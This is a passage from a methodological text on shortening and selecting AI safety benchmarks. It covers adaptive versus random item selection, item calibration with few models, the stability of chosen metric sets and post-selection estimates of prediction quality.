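Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found the three factors in safety scores, also tested both kinds of short test, using 5,255 items from eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. In each of 20 random splits of the models, they used three quarters to calibrate the items and choose the short tests, then predicted the full scores of the remaining quarter. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items of the same length, with the same number from each benchmark, and converted the results into full scores in the same way.

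They built one fixed 25-item test for each factor. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlations compare the order of models on the short and full tests.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal strictness** | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **Truthfulness** | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
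| **Contextual harm** | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the items clearly helped with strictness and truthfulness but hardly helped with contextual harm. Even the smallest of these errors, about 4 percentage points, is too large for decisions that depend on rare failures.

Adaptive tests needed only about ten items to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the cost saving at 97% to 99%, but ten random items would save just as much. Adaptive selection was more accurate, with errors 18% to 34% lower than those of ten random items. With 25 items, this advantage shrank to 4% to 21%, and with 50, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

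The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptively selected ones, and the two methods converged only beyond 100 items.

### Where the savings were small

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar study on six safety benchmarks. They held out ten models at a time and looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of those models correlated at 0.90 or higher with the full ranking. The table compares the methods at that length.

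| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIR 2024** | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| **Anthropic Red Team** | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| **HarmBench** | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **SimpleSafety** | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **WMDP (Bio)** | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
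| **SafetyBench** | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

AIR 2024, where the adaptive version needed only six of 5,694 items, is the exception. On SimpleSafety, a short screening test, the adaptive version needed a fifth of the items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive version had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556.

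The number of models may explain the SafetyBench result. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to calibrate 11,435 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues' HarmBench result does not necessarily conflict with the gains that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found there. The latter's comparison with random items measured errors in the score, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings, and a method can predict scores more accurately without ordering the models any better. The two studies also used different models.

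Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection should help most when discrimination varies widely between items, because a few items then provide most of the information. Their results support this only weakly. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafety, where adaptive selection clearly beat random selection, and most on WMDP (Bio), a test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, where the gain was small.

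### Why random items catch up

One reason is that only a few items on AIR 2024 discriminate sharply, and the adaptive test uses them up first. A larger random sample includes some of them by chance, and by about 50 items the methods perform alike.

The evidence from capability tests is similar. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of predicting a full score from 50 items on 19 benchmarks. Choosing items at random and fitting a regression cut the error by 37% compared with averaging the items. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%, so the prediction method mattered much more than the choice of items.

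Zhang and colleagues also found that when the tested models were better than those used for calibration, no existing method consistently beat the average score on a random sample of items. Both safety studies split their models at random, so the calibration models resembled the test models. Predictions for a new frontier model are therefore likely to be less accurate than those studies report.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured the errors from scoring models on random subsets of items from 70 text, image and agent benchmarks. Most subsets gave small errors, but a few gave large ones. Models tend to pass and fail the same items, so a subset with too many easy items raises every model's score, and testing more models does not average the error away. This may leave the ranking intact, but it could lift an unsafe model's score above a release threshold.

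Their remedy, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool of items. With a fifth of the items, it reduced the average error from 2.1 to 1.7 percentage points on text benchmarks and from 3.7 to 3.1 on agent benchmarks. The errors are larger on agent benchmarks, which are the tests evaluators most need to shorten. Keeping half the tasks, as in the example of D, is safer, since the average error was then 1.8 points even with random selection.

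Random items did not catch up in every study. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, searched directly for subsets that reproduce the full score. With 500 items from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, their method had an error of 0.38 points, compared with 1.04 for random selection. But they used item-level results from the many models on a public capability leaderboard, and safety evaluators rarely have such results for nearly as many models.

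An evaluator who can run 50 or more items per safety test should usually choose them at random. Random selection needs no calibration. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) argues that it also allows valid error bars without assuming that a statistical model of the items is correct.

Fifty items may still be too few to compare similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often short capability tests put two models in the right order. With ten items from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing items did this 80% of the time for models less than 3.5 points apart. Separating models with similar scores often took as many as 250 items. At that length, choosing items at random was competitive with the other methods.

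### Item values estimated from too few models

Choosing items by their information works only if the estimates of a and b are accurate. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, whereas safety benchmarks have at most a few hundred models and often more items than models. If every model above some level of θ passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. This is more likely to happen by chance when there are few models. Because information grows with a², selecting items by information favours those that separated the models by chance.

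To measure the problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. On average over ten splits, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

Regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. This is a large improvement from a small change in the calculation, so any evaluator who calibrates items should use regularisation. But the items that looked best still lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination when tested on other models.

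With very few models, even regularisation may fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for the two-parameter formula. Its regularised fit to 15 models did not converge and gave θ estimates from −15.9 to 11.1. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had 24 models, so it had to estimate two values per item from 24 passes and failures. It regularised both the item and model estimates to keep them stable.

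More detailed results can partly make up for a shortage of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding 50 test-takers with probabilities of passing to 100 with pass/fail results made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 with pass/fail results. A safety evaluator could approximate such probabilities by running each item several times and recording how often the model refuses, though calibration would then require more runs.

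### When to shorten and when to drop

Shortening tests is better than dropping them when the problem is cost and each test measures something the evaluator wants to keep. This mostly applies to tests with human graders or long agent tasks. Shortening question-and-answer tests saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues ran SafetyBench and WMDP (Bio), 12,708 questions in total, on 29 models for about $100, or less than $4 per model.

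Calibration also costs money, because it requires full runs on many models. Running D on 100 models to calibrate its tasks would cost $50,000 at $500 per model. That could pay off for a test that many developers will use for years. An evaluator with only a few models to test would do better to run a random half of the tasks.

Shortening tests doesn't fix double counting. If H1 and H2 each have 25 items instead of several hundred, an average of the five invented metrics still counts refusal twice. Shortening can also make the overlap harder to detect. In the earlier example of noisy scores, two 100-item tests of the same trait correlated at only 0.51. With 25 random items each, they would correlate at about 0.21 and could appear to measure different things. Evaluators should therefore measure redundancy on the full tests before shortening them.

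Shortening tests also doesn't reduce the number of scores that people have to read. Merging several tests into one short test would, but the merged score is harder to estimate from a few items when the tests reward opposite behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to estimate the average score across HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The rank correlation with the full average was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard. The reversed version is easier to estimate but no better as a safety score, because it rewards over-refusal.

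Shortening a test also does not fix weak validity, because the best short version is the one that most closely reproduces the full score, including its flaws. A short HarmBench that reproduces the full score will still mix refusal with the ability to recall copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise note that their short tests do not show that a benchmark predicts safety in real use.

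### Rare failures

Short tests are least suitable for finding rare, severe failures. Before choosing items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed those on which all the models got the same result, since such items cannot distinguish between them. For a threshold test, the removed items may be the most important. If every current model refuses a request for help with a biological weapon, the request is still worth repeating, because the next model might answer it.

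Items that nearly every model passes remain in the pool, but an adaptive test rarely selects them. If the weapons request has a = 2 and b = −3, a model with θ = 1 has a 99.97% chance of refusing it. The item's information is then about 0.0013, roughly 1/750 that of the disguised request in the earlier example. The adaptive test skips the item because the model is predicted to pass, but a threshold test is meant to check whether it does.

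Random selection does not avoid such items, but a small sample can easily miss the failures. If a model fails three items on a 300-item test, a random set of 25 items would miss all three about 77% of the time, and a set of ten would miss them about 90% of the time. Even a perfect score on 25 random items rules out only failure rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence. Evaluators should therefore run threshold tests in full and look for savings elsewhere in the suite.

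## Checking whether the chosen set is stable

The models in a score matrix are only a sample. Another laboratory would have tested different ones, and new releases will add more. If a selection method picks H1, T and D from one table and H2, O and T from a slightly different one, the evaluator has little reason to prefer either set. Evaluators also can't track a trend with a core set that changes with every batch of models. Selection stability is how similar the chosen sets are when an evaluator repeats the selection on resampled or new models. Checking it takes little extra work because the repeats use existing scores.

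### Why the choice changes

*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) gives three main causes of unstable selection: too few observations, features that closely resemble each other, and different sets of features that contain the same information. Features are the variables a method can select, which here are metrics, and the observations are models.

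Near-copies can easily replace each other in the chosen set. H1 and H2 tied for first place in the invented suite. In a real table their estimates would differ slightly, and whichever test happened to come out ahead would be picked. Ties also occur among later picks. Smola ran facility location on 50 overlapping subsets of models and found an exact tie among the first ten picks in 46 of the 50 runs on the text-embedding tasks, 24 on the merged leaderboards and none on the MMLU subjects.

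Small samples can change what the set measures, as well as which near-copy it includes. With squared correlations, O missed third place in the invented suite because it would have added only 0.51, against 0.84 for T or D. The gain from O depends on its correlation of −0.7 with H1. With only 24 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.86 to −0.41, so the gain could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.83. The gain from D is uncertain too, so an unlucky sample could put O, a test of over-refusal, in the set instead of D, a test of deception.

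Two sets can also be equivalent even when no metric in one matches a metric in the other. If a benchmark reports a total and a score for each half, any two of the three numbers give the third. A method that picks the two half scores in one run and the total and one half score in the next has selected the same information both times. According to Bommert and Rahnenführer, this would still count as unstable under every existing stability measure, and finding all the equivalent sets can take an impractical amount of computing.

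### Two cancer tests with three genes in common

Medical researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours to predict which patients' cancer would spread. Accurate predictions could spare the other patients chemotherapy. *Gene expression profiling predicts clinical outcome of breast cancer* (van 't Veer, Dai and colleagues, 2002) chose 70 genes using tumours from 78 patients. *Gene-expression profiles to predict distant metastasis of lymph-node-negative primary breast cancer* (Wang, Klijn and colleagues, 2005) chose 76 genes using tumours from 115 patients. Both lists predicted outcomes for further patients, but they had only three genes in common.

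The teams had used different equipment, patients and statistical methods, any of which might have explained the mismatch. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005), Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues ruled out these explanations by applying one method to one dataset and varying only which patients they used to choose the genes. The list still changed greatly, and many different lists predicted outcomes equally well. Many genes had similar correlations with survival, and these correlations fluctuated strongly from one group of patients to another, so which genes made the top 70 depended heavily on chance.

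In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients, far more than they had, before two lists of predictive genes typically shared half their genes.

The lists' predictions for patients were more alike than the genes they contained. In *Concordance among Gene-Expression-Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006) applied five predictors to the same 295 tumours, and four of them agreed significantly on which patients had a poor outlook. The 70-gene test and another test that was entering clinical use classified 77% to 81% of patients the same way. Fan and colleagues concluded that the four predictors probably tracked the same biology through different genes.

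Similar performance is reassuring only if the performance is good. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed seven large cancer studies using many random choices of training patients. The gene lists changed greatly with the choice of patients, and in five of the seven studies the predictions were no better than chance.

Benchmark scores share the three properties that Ein-Dor and colleagues found in the gene data. Many benchmarks correlate with general capability, the correlations are similar in size, and evaluators estimate them from few models. The problem is smaller because a suite has perhaps 40 metrics rather than thousands of genes. But a change in the selected metrics matters more to an evaluator than a change in the selected genes matters to a doctor. Switching from H1 to H2 interrupts a series of scores that readers were following,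 whereas two different gene tests can serve a patient equally well.

### Measuring stability

*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had proposed at least 16 measures of selection stability. The paper uses one by Sarah Nogueira and colleagues because it is the only one that meets five requirements. It works when the chosen sets differ in size, and it falls whenever the choice of metrics varies more. Its bounds do not depend on how many metrics there are or how many are chosen. It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and its expected value is constant when the choices are random.

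To calculate it, the evaluator repeats the selection on M resampled tables and records the share of runs, f, in which the method chose each of the p metrics. The variance of each metric's selection is

s² = M ÷ (M − 1) × f × (1 − f).

This is 0 for a metric that the method always or never chooses and highest for one that it chooses half the time. If k is the average number of metrics chosen per run, the stability is

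Φ = 1 − (average s² over all p metrics) ÷ ((k/p) × (1 − k/p)).

The denominator is the average variance to expect from random choices, so Φ is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose that ten resamples of the invented suite always give T, D and one refusal test, which is H1 five times and H2 five times. The variance is 10/9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.278 for H1 and for H2, and 0 for O, T and D. The average over the five metrics is 0.111. The method always chooses three of five, so the denominator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and

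Φ = 1 − 0.111 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.54.

Two random sets of three metrics from a suite of five share 1.8 members on average, so sharing two is barely better than chance. This is why the stability score is low even though the chosen sets always share at least two of their three members. Measures that do not correct for chance can make an unstable method look stable because it keeps most of the suite.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on 17,600 simulated datasets in which only six features affected the outcome. Stability was lower when methods picked more irrelevant features or missed more relevant ones, but prediction error showed no clear relationship with either mistake. In the simulations with the most difficult correlations, random forests, which average many decision trees, had the lowest prediction errors but sometimes missed all six relevant features. A good R² on held-out models is therefore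 weak evidence that a method has found the only reasonable set.

Stability is not enough by itself, since a method that always chose the first three metrics in alphabetical order would get a perfect stability score of 1.

### Unstable names and unstable content

The 0.54 in the example comes entirely from the method choosing H1 in some runs and H2 in others. If the evaluator treats them as one group, called H, the method chooses H, T and D in all ten runs. Every variance is then 0 and Φ is 1, so the content of the set is stable even though the names of the chosen metrics vary.

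Bommert and Rahnenführer developed measures that make this adjustment without fixed groups. For each pair of chosen sets, they count the shared features, then match the remaining ones across the two sets if their similarity reaches a threshold. Each feature can have only one partner, because otherwise a set with five refusal tests could look identical to a set with one. They then correct the total for the overlap expected from random sets. They estimate that overlap by simulation because it depends on how many similar features the data contain.

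With a threshold of 0.9, H1 and H2 count as a match, and the adjusted stability of the ten sets is 1. With a threshold of 0.95, they do not match, and the adjusted stability returns to 0.54. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold before seeing the result, and report stability by name as well as by content.

For safety metrics, the similarity measure should also account for the correlation's sign. One older measure that Bommert and Rahnenführer discuss uses the absolute correlation. With a threshold of 0.7, an absolute measure would treat H1 and O as interchangeable, so a selection that switched between them would look stable even though it dropped one side of the trade-off each time.

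An evaluator who finds stable content but unstable names can pick one name and keep it. Unstable content is more serious, because the data are not enough to determine which traits the core set should measure.

### Stability selection

Resampling can also help to choose the set. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that can be added to almost any selection method:

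1. Draw a random half of the models.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record the q metrics it chooses.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
4. Calculate the share of halves in which the method chose each metric.
5. Keep every metric whose share is at least a cutoff, π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated this kind of check with data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. A standard regression method, tuned for the best predictions, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the method chose them on random halves of the samples, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also added randomness to the method itself, all six unshuffled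 genes ranked at the top.

The procedure also limits the expected number of false selections, meaning metrics kept despite having no real relation to the outcome:

expected false selections ≤ q² ÷ ((2π − 1) × p)

With 40 metrics, five chosen from each half and a cutoff of 0.9, at most five metrics can reach the cutoff. The average number of false ones among them is at most 25 ÷ (0.8 × 40) ≈ 0.78.

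The formula follows from splitting the models into two halves many times. If the method does no better than chance on irrelevant metrics, the probability that it picks a given irrelevant metric from one half is at most q/p, here 5/40 or 1/8. The halves contain different models, so the probability that it picks the same irrelevant metric from both is at most 1/64. A metric chosen in 90% of halves is missing from only 10% of them, so the method must pick it from both halves in at least 80% of the splits. For an irrelevant metric, that share averages at most 1/64, so the probability that it reaches 0.8 is at most (1/64) ÷ 0.8, or about 2%. Multiplying by 40 metrics gives 0.78.

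Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 raises the limit to 3.1. The limit is useful only when the method chooses a small part of a large suite. When it chooses three metrics from the suite of five, the limit is 2.25 even with a cutoff of 0.9, which is so high that it is almost no use for a set of three.

The limit also depends on assumptions that score matrices often violate. The models should be independent draws from one population, but many are further-trained versions of others. The original method should be no worse than random guessing, which is a mild condition. The strongest assumption is that all irrelevant metrics are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change their chances of selection. A suite with five refusal tests and one truthfulness test is unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not satisfy it, though the limit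 held up well in their numerical tests.

### What a false selection means without an outcome

The gene studies had an outcome to predict, so a gene unrelated to that outcome was a false selection. A core set is chosen to represent the suite, not to predict an outcome. Every metric in the suite represents at least itself, so none is irrelevant in the way an unrelated gene was.

Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, define a selection error without using an outcome. They count how often stability selection keeps a metric that the original method would rarely choose from a fresh sample half the size of the full one. Such a metric was kept by luck, whatever it measures. Their variant, complementary pairs stability selection, uses both halves of every random split instead of drawing each half separately.

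If a rarely chosen metric is one with a selection probability of at most q/p, then

expected rarely chosen metrics kept ≤ (q/p) ÷ (2π − 1) × (the number that one run on half the models would pick).

In the example with 40 metrics, the multiplier is 0.125 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.16. Even if all five picks in a typical run were rarely chosen metrics, stability selection would keep at most 0.78 rarely chosen metrics on average. This matches the earlier limit, but this version does not require irrelevant metrics to be exchangeable or the original method to beat guessing, and it holds for any number of splits. It still assumes that the models are independent.

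Shah and Samworth also derive tighter limits by further assuming that, for each rarely chosen metric, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a distribution with a single peak. Such distributions were typical in their simulations. With 50 splits, the assumption lowers the limit in the example from 0.78 to 0.27.

None of this shows that a metric is worth having. Suppose T's scores were random numbers, unrelated to any other metric. With squared correlations, T would add 1.00 to coverage after H1, compared with 0.91 for D, so greedy selection would choose T second. It would do the same in most resamples, because no other metric ever predicts random numbers. Stability selection would then keep T as one of the most reliable choices. Only the admission checks, such as repeatability and evidence of validity, would exclude it.

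Near-copies cause the opposite mistake. H1 and H2 each appear in 50% of the runs in the earlier example, so with a cutoff of 0.9 the procedure drops both. It keeps T and D but no test of refusal, although every run included one. If a suite had five interchangeable refusal tests, each would appear in about 20% of runs, so the trait with the most tests would be the easiest to lose. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the remedy of measuring how often the method chooses at least one member of a related group. In the example, at least one of H1 and H2 appears in 100% of runs.

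### How stable benchmark selections have been

Smola measured stability by repeatedly using facility location to choose five benchmarks, each time on a random 80% of the models used for selection. A separate test left out each family of related models in turn. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of benchmarks that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of five score 0.11 if they share one benchmark, 0.43 if they share three and 1 if they are identical.

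| Score matrix | Models | Overlap between random subsets | Overlap with the full selection when a family is left out | R² on random held-out models | R² on left-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects of the MMLU knowledge test** | 5,452 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| **Text-embedding tasks** | 263 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| **Nine merged leaderboards** | 118 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
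| **Published scores of leading models** | 83 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On MMLU, the method picked the same five subjects in all 50 runs of the main experiment. This is slightly weaker evidence than 50 independent studies, because any two runs shared about 90% of their models. The result from leaving out model families is stronger evidence, though Smola identified families by model name, so some related models probably stayed in.

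On the merged leaderboards, the chosen sets typically shared only one or two benchmarks. That is still more than chance, since random sets of five from 114 benchmarks would have an average overlap of about 0.025. The low overlap did not measurably reduce R². The sets chosen from smaller samples of models had an R² 0.019 higher than the original set's, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.060. For the text-embedding tasks, the difference was 0.001. Smola concludes that these tables contain many proxies of similar quality. On the published scores of leading models, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.22, which is too wide to show whether the choice matters.

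Different objectives can also lead to different sets. On the merged leaderboards, facility location and explained variance shared only 21% of their five picks, yet the two sets predicted held-out models about equally well. On the MMLU subjects, the overlap was 80%.

A stable set can still make poor predictions about new kinds of models. On the text-embedding tasks, leaving out a family barely changed the selection, but R² fell from 0.77 to 0.62 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.87 across families. The drop was larger on HELM Lite, the suite of general capability tests, where the overlap was 0.94 but R² fell from 0.72 to 0.38. Models from a new developer can differ from earlier ones in ways that no set of five benchmarks captures.

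Resampling also can't show what would happen if the scores became unreliable. Smola simulated leaked test questions by adding 20 percentage points to the scores of a random 30% of models on MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject, one of the five the method had always picked. In 20 repetitions, the subject was never among the first five picked, and its median rank was 14th, down from third.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found two nearly equal sets of five benchmarks. Their greedy method chose GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot, and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026. They then checked all 53,130 possible sets of five from their 25 low-cost candidates. The best set kept the first three benchmarks but replaced the two mathematics tests with a different mathematics test and τ²-bench Telecom, in which an agent handles customer service tasks. Its median error was 4.47 points, compared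 with 4.55 for the greedy set.

That difference of 0.08 is too small to justify preferring either set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can vary by one to three points between runs of the same test, and they chose and scored both sets on the same table. But only one of the sets includes a test of agents, so two sets with almost the same error can measure noticeably different things.

Some benchmarks are much harder to replace than others. GPQA Diamond was the first pick in all six of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's greedy searches, which used three objectives, each with and without a restriction to cheap tests. Later picks varied more, and three of the first five benchmarks were replaced when the unrestricted search aimed to preserve the order of models instead of minimising the median error.

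An evaluator can look for such alternatives by listing every set whose coverage is within, say, 1% of the best. Metrics that appear in all of these sets are hard to replace, while the evaluator can choose among the others on grounds other than coverage. In the invented suite, with squared correlations, {H1, T, D} and {H2, T, D} tie for the best coverage at 4.30. The next best set reaches only 3.98, so T and D are hard to replace, and the evaluator can choose either H1 or H2 as the refusal test.

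All these results come from capability scores. Among the safety datasets, choices made from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' table should be fairly repeatable, because it has many more models than benchmarks. Petrova and Burden's dataset has fewer models than behaviours, just as the gene studies had fewer patients than genes, so a selection from it would probably change considerably with different models.

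### Group first, then select

The evidence favours separating the choice of traits, which resampling can test, from the choice between near-copies, which it can't settle:

1. Put near-copies into groups.
2. Resample whole families of models.
3. Select groups instead of individual metrics, and record how often the method chooses each one.
4. Choose one metric to represent each selected group, using validity and cost, and keep it.

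**Grouping.** Two metrics belong together if they have a high positive correlation that remains after adjusting for capability and does not change sign between developers. Every pair in a group should meet the correlation threshold. Otherwise, a group can include two dissimilar metrics because each is similar to a third. For example, if A and C each correlate with B at 0.9, their correlation with each other may be as low as 0.62. The evaluator should also read the test items, since two metrics can correlate because they share a scoring method.

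**Resampling.** Splitting the models in half at random would often separate versions of the same model, making agreement between the halves partly automatic. Splitting by family avoids this. Eight developers, for example, can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a computer can run the selection on both groups in every split. Eight developers are too few, and too different from each other, for the formulas above to give a trustworthy limit on errors, but the selection frequencies still show how much the choice depends on particular developers.

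Halving a small table can make the selection look less stable than it is, because the full table gives better estimates than either half. An evaluator with only 24 models would do better to leave out one family at a time, as Smola did, even though this is a less demanding test.

The simplest way to select groups of metrics is to scale the metrics in each group to equal variance, average them and treat the average as one metric. This also stops a trait with many tests from dominating the calculation. In the invented suite, the candidates become H, O, T and D.

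Grouping can reveal instability that double counting had hidden. With squared correlations and three places, H, T and D now have exactly the same coverage as O, T and D, at 3.52 out of 4. Refusal had beaten over-refusal earlier only because its two tests were counted separately. The selection could now switch between the two from one resample to the next, which would change what the set measures. With negative correlations set to zero, the two best sets both contain H and O, and differ only in whether the third metric is T or D.

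If resampling cannot settle such a choice, the evaluator should decide by the severity of the harm or add another place to the set. With four places, the set contains all four groups, so the evaluator no longer has to choose among them. Mandatory metrics need no selection frequency because they are in the set whatever the correlations are.

The evaluator now has to choose between H1 and H2 based on cost and the admission checklist, because their correlations don't help. For instance, if H1 contained copyright items like those in HarmBench, that would be a good reason to prefer H2. After the choice is made, a slightly higher correlation for the other test in next month's table is not a reason to switch.

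The evaluator should publish the groups, their selection frequencies and the reason for choosing each representative. If the method chose refusal in every resample but H1 in only half, readers will then know that refusal is a stable choice and that including H1 was a matter of judgement.

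## Estimating how good the set is after choosing it from the data

After choosing a core set, an evaluator will want to publish how well it predicts the metrics left out. The easiest figure to report, the R² calculated from the score matrix used to choose the set, is usually too high because the evaluator picked the set for doing well on those scores. Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its methods keep error bars valid when the same data are used both to choose what to estimate and to estimate it.

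### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 candidate sets all have a true R² of 0.60, and the evaluator estimates each R² with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best-looking set therefore appears to have an R² of about 0.69, 0.09 too high, even though none of the 20 estimates is biased by itself. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

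The winner's estimate exceeds its true value by about 0.06 on average with five candidates and 0.13 with 100. Ordinary error bars don't correct for this, so with 20 equally good candidates, a standard 95% confidence interval for the winner contains the true value only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰).

In practice the excess is often smaller, because candidate sets share metrics and the evaluator tests them on the same models, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.75, the excess in the example halves to about 0.05. The excess also shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the others, since chance errors then rarely change which set is chosen. But a search through a suite of 40 metrics compares far more than 20 sets, which tends to increase the excess.

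### Promised and realised quality

Smola measured how far such figures can be from the truth. For sets of five benchmarks chosen to maximise explained variance, he calculated the promised R², which is the R² each set would reach if the estimated correlations were exact. He then measured the realised R² on models that were not used to choose the set.

| Score matrix | Promised R² | Realised R² | Gap | Part of the gap from missing scores |
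|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects of the MMLU knowledge test** | 0.921 | 0.920 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| **Text-embedding tasks** | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Nine merged leaderboards** | 0.709 | 0.593 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Published scores of leading models** | 0.756 | −0.085 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The estimate of how much variation the chosen set would explain was almost exact when there were thousands of models and no missing scores. But with 83 models and two thirds of the scores missing, a set estimated to explain three quarters of the variation predicted scores worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

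The winner's curse isn't the only reason for the gap of 0.84. The promise assumes that every new model has scores on all five benchmarks, but many held-out models lacked some of them. The missing scores account for 0.19 of the gap here and for nearly all of the gap on the merged leaderboards. Most of the rest probably comes from badly estimated correlations, which lead the evaluator to choose poor proxies and give them the wrong weights in the predictions. Choosing the set in advance would prevent only the poor choice of proxies.

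### What the published figure describes

Before correcting an estimate, the evaluator has to decide whether it describes one chosen set or the procedure for choosing sets. Smola averaged the realised R² over 50 splits of the models, choosing a new set each time. This average is the quality to expect from the selection procedure. It also describes a single set well if the choice is stable, as on the MMLU subjects, but if the choice is unstable, as on the merged leaderboards, any one set could be better or worse than the average. An evaluator who publishes a single core set should say which of the two the figure describes.

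The meaning of a metric's weight in a prediction also depends on which other metrics are in the set. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) argue in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* that a regression weight is defined only relative to the other predictors. In the invented suite, with all metrics scaled to equal variance, predicting D from H1 alone gives H1 a weight of 0.30. Adding H2 lowers that weight to 0.16. Both weights are correct for their respective sets of predictors. The evaluator should estimate the weights within the chosen set, and shouldn't treat a metric's absence from the set as evidence that the metric is unrelated to D.

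R² also depends on the average used for comparison. Smola used models released before January 2025 to choose five benchmarks from data collected by the research group Epoch AI, then predicted the scores of later models. With facility location, R² was 0.635 when the predictions were compared with guessing the older models' average. But the newer models scored far higher overall, so any set could raise its R² by registering that improvement. Against the newer models' own average, R² was −0.963. The five benchmarks showed that the new models were better than the old ones but did not help distinguish the new models from one another.

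Safety scores could mislead in the same way. If new models refuse many more harmful requests than old ones, a core set can get a high R² just by reflecting that change. The evaluator should report R² against the new models' own average, along with the number of new models with the scores needed to calculate it. In Smola's test on newer text-embedding models, the hub method looked best, with an R² of 0.751 against 0.734 for facility location. However, only 24 of the 57 new models had a score on any of the hub method's five picks, while 50 had a score on any of facility location's. Against the new models' own average, the hub method's R² was 0.225 and facility location's was 0.515.

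### Choosing on some models and estimating on others

The simplest remedy is data splitting. The evaluator divides the models into two groups, chooses the set using one and estimates its quality using the other. Because the second group had no influence on the choice, ordinary confidence intervals are valid. A committee can choose the set by looking at charts, arguing and changing its mind, as long as nobody looks at the second group until the set is final.

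Data splitting assumes that the two groups are independent, and it costs precision. If a share f of the models goes to the choice, the interval is about

1 ÷ √(1 − f)

times as wide as one calculated from all the models. That is 1.41 times as wide with half the models and 1.73 times with two thirds. The choice itself also gets worse, because it rests on fewer models.

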